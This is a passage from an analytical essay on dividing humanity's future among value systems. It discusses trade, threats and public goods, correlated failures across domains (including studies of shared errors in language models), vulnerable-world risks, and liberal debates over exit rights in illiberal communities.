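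The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the utilitarians took all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, even though the majority would have only a tiny fraction of the stars. The utilitarians might get this deal even if they started with few resources, because the majority would care little about the other galaxies.

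Groups can trade in this way when they want different things from the universe. One might need rocky planets at a comfortable distance from a star, while another could use any matter. Some would want resources soon, to help people who are already alive, and others would be happy to wait. Some might accept a distant galaxy despite the risk that aliens had already settled it. Two groups could also share the same resources by creating what Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one valued only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could build a society whose members were both blissful and wise. In each case the two value systems are resource-compatible, meaning that the same stock of resources can nearly satisfy both.

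An October 2025 proposal called stratified utopia applies this idea to the whole future. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, from exotic ones, such as maximising the wellbeing in the universe. Mundane values would govern Earth and its surroundings, and increasingly exotic values would govern shells of space further out. In the inner shells, people would live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farms. The outermost might contain vast numbers of simple minds in constant euphoria, or matter arranged for a purpose nobody alive today could understand.

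A small bargaining model supports the proposal. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and y its fraction of distant resources. Each side cares a hundred times as much about one kind of resource as about the other:

mundane utility = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic utility = x + 100y

If they split everything evenly, x and y are both 0.5, and each side gets 50 + 0.5, or 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. Two standard theories of bargaining select the second division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

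If someone thinks both sides are equally likely to be right and counts each side's best outcome as 1, then in the model, giving everything to one side has an expected value of 0.50. An even split also has an expected value of 0.50, while specialisation has 0.99. Division can therefore nearly double expected value even if value is linear in resources, provided that the two sides value different resources.

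This result depends on the hundred-to-one ratio. If each side cared only twice as much about its favourite resource, an even split would give each side 1.5 and specialisation would give each 2, a gain of a third. If both sides cared a hundred times as much about the distant galaxies as about the other resource, they would have nothing to trade, because every galaxy one side gained would be an equal loss to the other.

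The proposal's author considers stratified utopia the most desirable future given how uncertain people are about morality, but puts its likelihood at only about 5%. The estimate multiplies four probabilities:

- 75% that resources go to the value systems that care about them most;
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when humanity divides the cosmos;
- 45% that mundane values remain focused on nearby resources;
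- 30% that the arrangement lasts.

Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1%. The author calls this calculation naive and says further thought could easily change the result. Each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions could well be related. For example, a world that had managed to divide the cosmos efficiently might also be unusually good at keeping agreements.

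One critic complained that the author had started with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it. They thought a war over values would probably leave one winner in control of everything. The critic also noted that some people condemn each other's utopias. One person might see the natural world as a hell of animal suffering, while another sees life in an environment run entirely by AI as a kind of torture. Giving each a territory would satisfy neither, because each objects to what happens in the other's.

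The author replied that people who are horrified by nature usually care about the amount of suffering, and so care far more about the rest of the universe than about Earth. The bargaining model supports this reply up to a point. Suppose the exotic side also loses h points if nearby space remains entirely natural, and half as much if half of it does. Specialisation gives that side 100 − h, and an even split gives it 50.5 − h/2. It prefers to specialise as long as h is below 99, so it would prefer an even split only if its horror at nature near Earth almost equalled its interest in everything far away. But the author had no good answer for people who care only that no suffering exists on Earth, and said only that they seem rare. Disputes over holy places are more common. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, others would mourn the destruction of the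 al-Aqsa Mosque, and more space elsewhere would not compensate either group.

### Which moral views gain from trade

Forethought thinks trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but expects it to do little for people whose views are linear in resources and give the distant future full weight. On such a view, more resources are always better, and the best use of matter is probably very specific. People with two different views of this kind would rarely find a hybrid that both considered nearly as good as their own ideal. Trade may even be hardest between people with similar views. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but follow different gods, neither can offer the other much, while both could trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment.

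If the correct view is linear, the value of the future would therefore depend largely on how many resources that view's supporters had before trading. Most people today have no plans for distant galaxies, so altruists may make up an unusually large share of those who do. Forethought roughly guesses that their share would be ten times as large as in the whole population, so if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. Great wealth could reduce that advantage, because selfish people who had all the comforts they wanted might want the galaxies too. The date of the bargain would then matter, since people today might settle for ordinary comforts and leave the galaxies to others.

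A mostly-great future also becomes less likely if some groups carry out threats. Forethought assumes that threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, and gets different results for different moral views:

| How the correct view counts value | Would trade lead to a mostly-great future? |
|---|---|
| **Ceiling on value; bads cancel goods and do not weigh much more heavily** | Likely |
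| **Ceiling on value; bads cancel goods but weigh much more heavily** | Unlikely |
| **Ceiling on goods, with bads counted separately** | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing |
| **No ceiling; bads do not weigh much more heavily** | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others |
| **No ceiling; bads weigh much more heavily** | Unlikely |

The theories in the second and third rows differ in when they apply the ceiling. A theory can subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to the result, so that extra happiness can offset some suffering. Or it can apply the ceiling to the goods alone. In that case, once the goods reach the ceiling, more happiness cannot offset any bads, and each further bad makes the future worse.

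If nobody carried out threats, only the linear views would fall short. Forethought concludes that humanity should give at least a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this would take so little from the others. In the three-system example, suppose the two less likely systems each need only 1% of the resources, while the most likely one is linear. Giving them 1% each and the linear system the remaining 98% yields an expected value of 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.3 + 0.3, or about 0.99. Equal thirds yield 0.73, and the shared path only 0.40.

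That sum treats the best future on each view as equally important. A supporter of the linear view could object that its best future matters a thousand times more than a single contented galaxy. Giving up 2% of that future would then lower expected value by 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.02, or 8, while the gains on the other two views would add only 0.6. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to put different moral theories on a common scale and reports no consensus on which is right, or on whether such comparisons mean anything. Without a common scale, people cannot calculate how much to hedge, though most would probably agree that a view with a fair chance of being right deserves some weight.

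### Threats and extortion

Trade requires groups that control their own resources, and such groups can also threaten each other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice whether or not he gives in, because animals may suffer if he refuses, and if he gives in she uses the resources for things he considers worthless.

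Even rare threats could cancel the gains from trade if causing harm takes far fewer resources than doing good. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does a hundred times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The harm would slightly outweigh all the good that the other 99% produced. Threats could also do damage when nobody carries them out, because people with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others and could gradually lose their resources to groups with fewer scruples.

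Such threats are a serious problem for domains without a common authority, since their borders would not stop Alice from hurting animals inside her own territory. A common authority could ban these threats, but Forethought is not sure that groups would agree on a legal system to do so, or that it would last. Someone would also have to distinguish threats from ordinary policies. A group that already mistreats animals and offers to stop in exchange for something might be proposing a fair trade or extorting Bob, depending on whether it would have mistreated them if Bob did not exist.

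On a shared path, fewer parties could threaten one another, though rulers could still threaten their subjects. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. It says it has not studied threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on them because explaining how threats work could encourage people to make them.

### Goods that everyone values a little

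Two groups that each value their own project linearly can at most double their results by trading. In the best case, each gets almost everything it wants from both halves of the resources instead of only its own. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred groups would have to find a single hybrid that was nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of cooperation that could achieve much more. A moral public good is something, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves.

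Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of civilisations at 0.001. Without an agreement, everyone makes self-simulations and each person gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a value of 1,000, because each values all million galaxies.

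A more detailed example has $100 trillion to spend and up to 10 billion people. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g,

where x is spending on their own basic needs, y is spending on their self-simulations and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person controls everything** | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
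| **10 billion people, each acting alone** | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| **10 billion people who coordinate** | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar of self-simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. But with coordination, each dollar a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good, so the exchange is worth making, though it would not be with fewer than 5 billion people.

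The results support dispersing power but not dividing humanity into sovereign domains. Each person would like to go on simulating themselves while others pay for the shared good. Forethought therefore wants many people to hold power under one government, or a few, that can tax them. Neither a dictatorship nor millions of independent communities with full control of their own resources would serve this purpose well.

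Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace taxes. One holdout can block a contract that requires everyone to sign, and if it requires only 90% of people, each person may hope to be in the other 10%. Someone with advanced technology might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to pay for it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by contrast, argues that democracies can keep providing public goods, redistributing wealth peacefully and accommodating disagreement in the far future, and that humanity should adapt existing institutions instead of inventing radically new ones.

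Forethought also considers cooperation between people who never make contact. If the universe contains huge numbers of people who reason alike, one person's choice of the shared good is evidence that many others have chosen it too. On some theories of rational choice, that evidence is a reason to choose it. A dictator who accepted such a theory would fund the shared good even with nobody on Earth to bargain with, so the way humans divided power would matter less. This argument relies on a disputed theory of choice and on the existence of those distant people.

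The result also depends on what people want. If they always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, as many people seem to do with charity today, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of power will change the total spent on those goods. If people's selfish wants are limited, a dictator may spend more on shared goods, since satisfying one selfish person takes fewer resources than satisfying 10 billion. The most popular good also may not be the best one. For example, a group could pool its resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. Nationalists who cared a hundred times as much about their nation as about humanity would do better by coordinating with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

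Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between 10,000 and a million people should share power if the only aim is a near-best future, assuming that they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people alive today. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the coups that often produce it, both of which would favour a wider distribution. It counts people with power rather than territories, so a single well-organised world could share power widely enough.

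### Variety for its own sake

Diversity may be useful even to people who don't value it in itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when people care intensely about different causes. One person works on curing cancer, another helps the homeless, and a few explore unusual moral ideas, most of which are mistaken. But if diversity were only a way to discover the right values, or a hedge against having the wrong ones, there would be much less reason to want it once people knew what was best.

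Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that variety also has value of its own. It compares a world where a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives with one that has the same number of identical copies of the happiest of them. Most theories of population ethics rank the world of copies higher. Making everyone in the varied world as happy as its happiest member would improve it, and its levels of happiness would then match those in the world of copies. A ranking based only on those levels must treat the improved world and the world of copies as equally good, so it must place the copies above the original varied world.

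MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He thinks most people would rather live through many wonderful experiences than repeat the single best one forever, even if they could never get bored. He proposes that each life or experience adds light to its place on a map of possible kinds, and to nearby places. More light always makes a place brighter, but by less and less, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for suffering.

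In a toy version, the map is a grid of nine squares. A good experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and all adjacent ones, including diagonals, and a square with x units of welfare has a brightness of x/(x + 1). If 18 units of welfare all come from one kind of experience in the middle of an edge, six squares get 3 units each, and the total brightness is 6 × 0.75, or 4.5. If the same welfare comes equally from four kinds in the corners, it reaches all nine squares, and the total is about 5.7. With more welfare, the four kinds together can approach a total of 9, while the single kind on the edge always stays below 6.

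This view gives protected domains a value that does not depend on uncertainty about values. Two communities with sufficiently different kinds of experience each add their full value to the total, even if everyone knows which community is better. But separate domains do not guarantee variety. A thousand domains that copied the most successful one would add little, and a single authority that valued variety could deliberately create many kinds of life. On MacAskill's preferred version of the view, near-copies lose value only when there are enormous numbers of them, so he expects it to agree closely with ordinary total utilitarianism in a world of today's size.

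MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his proposal. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, then once a world contains enough torment of one kind, more of it counts for very little. A domain could add a trillion tormented near-copies, and a slightly pleasant new experience might make up for all of them. MacAskill could instead let the badness of suffering add up without limit, but goodness would still be capped, so a tiny chance of one sufficiently cruel domain could outweigh all the variety that the others provided.

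## Whether the domains would fail together

A mistake on a shared path could kill everyone, but if humanity were divided into separate domains, some people might survive. The added safety depends on whether the domains would fail independently, fail for the same reason or destroy one another.

Suppose a civilisation that follows one value specification has a 0.3 chance of making a fatal error, meaning one that leads to extinction or permanent collapse. If ten domains each run the same risk and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, so humanity almost certainly survives. But three of the ten domains still fail on average, so a randomly chosen person is no safer than under a single specification. Division helps the long-term future most if survivors can resettle the territory of the failed domains.

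Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate parts. If there is also a 0.1 chance of such a failure across all ten domains, for example from a defect in software they all use, the chance of losing everything becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^10, which is almost exactly 0.1. Creating more domains cannot bring it below 0.1.

One domain's error could also destroy the others. If each of ten domains independently has a chance r of destroying everyone, the risk to humanity is 1 − (1 − r)^10. If a single shared path has a 0.3 chance of a fatal error, ten domains would be more dangerous once r exceeds about 0.035, which is little more than a tenth of the path's risk.

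The table gives the chance of losing everything when each domain has a 0.3 chance of destroying itself, alone or combined with one of the other dangers.

| Number of domains | Independent failures only | Plus a 10% chance of a shared flaw | Plus a 1% chance that each domain destroys everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 9% | 18% | 11% |
| **4** | 0.8% | 11% | 5% |
| **10** | 0.0006% | 10% | 10% |
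| **100** | almost zero | 10% | 63% |

If harm can spread, four is the safest number of domains on these figures, because each domain after that adds more danger than protection. Real domains would probably face all three kinds of failure, so the question is how likely shared flaws and spreading harm are.

### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

If domains let AI make many of their important decisions, they could all make the same mistake because their AI systems share it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses.

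*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and designs. If domains all want the most accurate AI, they may therefore choose systems that make similar errors.

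Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% received none. Some of that difference is harmless, since firms with good judgement would all reject the same unsuitable people.

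A similar objection applies to the exam results. People who have never met tend to fail the same hard questions, and models might too. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used data from the same two leaderboards but allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models did not seem correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot show whether the models share flaws or just find the same questions hard.

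The distinction hardly matters for survival. Suppose ten domains must all cope with the same new technology. There is a one-in-three chance that the technology is very hard to handle, in which case each domain has a 0.9 chance of destroying itself. Otherwise it is harmless. Each domain's overall risk is still 0.3, and the domains have nothing in common except the problem they face. Yet the probability that all ten fail is 1/3 × 0.9^10, or about 12%, compared with about 6 in a million if their risks were independent.

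### Several versions of one program

Software engineers have long tried to make systems safer by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a missile-defence program without communicating. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

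Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They tested 48 AI-written versions on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the program's specification. Domains could have the same problem if they all worked from one founding charter, even if each used a different AI to interpret it.

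Voting still helped a lot. A single version failed 387 times in a million on average, while three versions voting failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million, so shared mistakes removed most of the theoretical benefit.

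Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of passing every test for a problem from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or instructions.

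### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Governments also have to predict the future, and AI forecasters' errors seem to be correlated too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy alone.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but takes that range from separate research. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so some of the correlation may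 reflect shared ignorance rather than shared bias. The models are also several generations old.

Choosing how to live has no agreed right answer, so open-ended questions may be a better guide to how AI would affect a domain's values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such questions and used software to score how similar their answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while randomly paired answers scored between 10% and 20%. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

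Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of answers, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. They also object that answers to the same question will naturally resemble each other. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas were more than 80% similar in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for this. But neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions. Changing the instructions made the models' answers more varied, which suggests that domains could get more diversity from existing AI if they asked for it.

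Differences in how models write may protect against shared errors more than differences in what they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how alike 38 models write by compressing their texts in pairs, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The pairs of models that wrote most differently still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but their excess agreement was about half that of the pairs that wrote most alike. Differences in meaning alone had almost no effect. This is tentative evidence that two communities with opposite creeds could still make the same errors if similar AI advised both.

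None of these studies measured fatal errors in government, and future domains might train AI on different data or keep people in charge of the most important decisions. The results therefore cannot show whether the chance of a fatal shared flaw is one in ten or one in a thousand. But they do make complete independence hard to believe, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared flaw would make the loss of all ten domains about 170 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

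### Inventions that one domain could use against all

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed so far, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition:

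- states have little ability to stop people before they do something terrible;
- the world has little ability to solve problems between states;
- people's motives vary so much that some will act destructively.

Individuals or governments could cause the devastation. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials, so that one angry person could destroy a city. A new weapon could also give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, which might lead even peaceful governments to attack. Or a profitable process could do a little harm with each use and disastrous harm in total, while no single user had enough reason to stop.

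The hypothesis concerns devastation, which need not be as bad as extinction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, quotes his definition of devastation: at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think that r, the likelihood that a domain kills everyone, is low.

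Protected domains without a common authority would keep two features of the semi-anarchic condition. They would have no government above them, and they would deliberately preserve people's different aims. Each could police its own members strictly, but everyone's safety would depend on the least careful domain. A domain might take risks to keep up with its competitors, or might extort resources by threatening to use a dangerous weapon.

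### Attack and defence between the stars

If the domains shared a planet, a pathogen released in one could soon reach the others. Whether distance would protect settlements in space is disputed. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe, partly because the technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used to direct one at the Earth. In his view, settlements would also grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, and each would have reason to fear weapons that the others could build.

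Émile P. Torres makes a similar argument about the whole galaxy in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). A government cannot enforce laws across distances that take light many years to cross. Deterrence would be unreliable too, because the victims might not know who had attacked them, or might be dead before they could retaliate. Each civilisation could then strike first for fear that another was about to.

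According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), it is plausible that star systems will be much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But if technology stops advancing while defenders are ahead, their advantage could last indefinitely.

These arguments concern different kinds of attack. A defender's threat to ruin a star system can deter a conqueror, but not an attacker who only wants the system ruined. Such an attacker would not need to land troops or hold territory. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy could probably send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. A civilisation that could do this could presumably send weapons just as fast. If a weapon left a star ten light years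 away at 99% of the speed of light, the light from its launch would arrive only about five weeks before the weapon did.

Domains might survive such attacks by spreading out or hiding, and most groups would have no motive to attack. So strong defences make the survival of many domains more likely, but they do not show that r is close to zero. Even a tiny r matters if there are enough domains. If a million settlements each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, the total risk would be about 63%.

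A forum post called *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes this argument about disasters that could destroy a whole galaxy, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light. One reader replied that no disaster could reach every probe if they left in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. That is not quite right, because light travels faster than any probe and would eventually catch up in a static universe. But the reader is right that some settlements will be safe once the expansion of the universe has isolated their groups of galaxies, which will take 100 to 150 billion years for ours.

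Another comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most of the proposed disasters either allow a defence or depend on doubtful physics. Settlers could probably shoot down self-replicating machines, for example, if they noticed them early. There is no defence against vacuum decay, but we don't know whether anyone could cause it. The danger is much greater on Earth, because domains would be close together and a pathogen requires no unknown physics.

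### An authority with one task

Neighbours can leave a domain alone if it can only ruin itself, but if it can kill them too, they need to stop it beforehand, because nobody will be left to punish it. That seems to require an authority that can inspect and intervene in every domain. Supervising only some of them would still help. With ten domains and r at 0.035, perfect supervision of nine would cut the risk from 30% to 3.5%, although people who wanted to build a forbidden weapon would then have a good reason to move to the tenth.

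Forethought describes treaties that AI could enforce between two independent countries, so the authority would not have to be a world government. Each country would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty and let the other verify this. This would require a much better understanding of how AI works internally than anyone has now. Each country would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden an army of machines that the treaty did not cover.

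How far the authority would have to intrude depends on the technology. Inspectors could watch only a few sites if a deadly weapon needed an installation the size of a city, but they would have to watch homes if someone could make the weapon at home. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects a suspicious act. An authority with a single task could therefore still be present in everyone's life. A community that valued privacy, or whose religion forbade such machines, could not live as it wished.

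A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends Bostrom against readers who think he recommends mass surveillance and global governance unconditionally. He says mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, and that the case for both policies is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. People can therefore agree with his reasoning and still reject surveillance because they think a technology that dangerous is unlikely.

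A limited authority would also need a rule for adding new dangers to its list, so that it could respond to inventions its founders had not foreseen. But it could use that rule to call any unpopular way of life a danger. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a domain that wanted to build a superintelligence was practising its values or threatening everyone. The safest rule may be to let the authority ban only specific technologies that could kill people outside a domain, and to make it explain each ban in public, though this would slow it down in an emergency.

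In space, the authority would have to act locally, since an order from Earth could arrive years too late. Every expedition could carry an AI monitor that stopped forbidden experiments. But monitors that all had the same design would bring back the danger of a shared flaw. They might all miss the same weapon, or all mistake a harmless activity for an attack and kill the settlers.

The monitors would improve humanity's chance of survival only if their own chance of killing everyone was lower than the risk they removed, which is about 9.6% with ten domains and r at 1%. Requiring two different monitors to agree before using force would make a mistaken attack less likely, but it would also make them more likely to miss a real weapon. The experiments with AI-written programs suggest that the two would often make the same mistake anyway.

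### How much value to give up for safety

Making everyone safer can lose more value than it protects. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but gives up 5% of the future's value. The expected value is 0.95 with this government and 0.99 without it. Someone who tried only to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe would still choose the world government.

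The example covers only one century, and the comparison changes if the danger recurs. If the risk were 1% in every century, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving six centuries. After that, each further century would be worth less in expectation without the government than with it. Over thousands of centuries, the government would be far better, unless the danger passed or people found a defence that sacrificed less. The same reasoning applies to permanent domains that remain able to destroy each other.

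The total risk also depends on the number of domains. With ten, it exceeds 5% once each has more than about a 0.5% chance of destroying everyone. An authority that removed that risk would then be worth having even if it reduced the value of the future by 5%. A less intrusive authority might reduce that value much less. If the reduction were only 0.5%, the authority would be worth having even to remove the original 1% risk, since the expected value would be 0.995 with it and 0.99 without it. People who disagree about whether to have a common authority may therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about how much freedom and diversity the authority would destroy.

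The calculation also counts extinction as the loss of all the future's value. Forethought thinks that if a disaster killed humans but spared most other mammals, another species would probably develop a civilisation eventually, and that aliens might otherwise settle this part of the universe. If these successors were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less. The 1% risk would then reduce the future's expected value by only 0.25%, and the original world government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 20%. But nobody knows whether another species would build a civilisation, or whether it would treat its members any better than humans do.

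## What is owed to those inside a badly run domain

Even if no domain could harm its neighbours, the people inside a badly run one would still have to live with its mistakes. Protection might also make those mistakes last longer, because a guarantee that stops outsiders from imposing their values also stops them from helping. If humanity were divided into a thousand equal domains, one bad domain would hold about eight million people at today's population. After a generation or two, most of them would have been born there and never have chosen it.

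The designs for protected domains mostly address this objection by including a right to leave. How well this works depends on who can actually leave and what they lose by going.

### Whether freedom to leave is enough

Most liberals agree that people must be free to form and leave associations. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, notes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking these freedoms are enough. According to Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, Kukathas argues that a state that promoted personal autonomy would be taking sides, because many communities place no value on it.

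Other liberals ask for more. Brian Barry would enforce equal respect for individuals even where this damages a religious or cultural community. Will Kymlicka makes more allowance for culture, but he would oppose state support for a community that systematically violated its adult members' autonomy.

Kukathas admits that toleration can have terrible results. In the lecture *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas (2001) imagines a Federation of Liberty, where nobody may use force except in self-defence. Some of its communities hold people against their will. Anyone who escapes may take refuge elsewhere, and nobody has to send them back, but outsiders may not go in to free the rest. Captives may appoint agents to rescue them, but the agents have no right to search a community for people who want rescuing, so a captive who cannot get a message out has no one to act for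 them. Kukathas accepts that even slavery might be lawful in such a society.

His later book, *The Liberal Archipelago*, gives outsiders more reason to act, since a community that impedes exit loses its claim to toleration. But someone has to find out what the community is doing, which requires the kind of inspection the Federation forbids.

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave does little for people who have no realistic chance of using it. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and grow up believing that obedience is their role. So the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A woman who leaves can also lose her family and everyone she knows, so she may reasonably prefer to stay and be treated fairly. Baccarini and Perhat agree in *Living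 According to Conscience* that people who want to leave need the capabilities to do so, as well as freedom from coercion by their community.

Poor people might need money and somewhere to live, and children might need an education that their parents consider corrupting. A state that guaranteed all this would have to decide what every child must learn, which is the kind of decision Kukathas doesn't want it to make. In his *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh makes a related complaint about Okin's earlier work. He says that making minorities reform before they receive group rights is "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive." He points out that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Outsiders who saw only submission misunderstood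 them. Their example is a good warning against assuming that other people are indoctrinated, but these girls went to school with people from outside their community, so we can learn much less from it about a girl whose parents keep her at home.

### Two American cases

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three Amish fathers who refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16, and a court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It reasoned that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare children for Amish life, since they would learn farming and household skills at home. Wisconsin argued that children who later left would be badly prepared for the outside world. The Court answered that nobody had shown that former members became a burden on society.

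Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and hardly considered the children's. Only one child, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs led her to reject high school. Douglas wanted a court to hear from the others.

If freedom to leave is enough, the decision is easy to defend, since the children could leave once they grew up. On Okin's view, the Court let a community withhold some of the education that would have made leaving practical. Wang (2009), in *Making Sect Life Better*, asks why the Amish ban high school when education usually raises earnings so much. Wang's answer extends a model by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, in which demanding rules can strengthen a religious group by driving away half-hearted members and making outside activities less attractive to the rest. If the Amish ban works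 this way, it protects the community partly by making it harder to leave.

*Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) is a harder case for Kukathas because Julia Martinez did not want to leave. She belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 tribal rule, children of men who married outsiders were members, but children of women who did so were not. Her children grew up on the reservation, yet they could not vote in tribal elections and would have no right to stay in the family home after she died. Martinez could have left at any time, but leaving would have meant giving up the tribal membership she wanted for her children.

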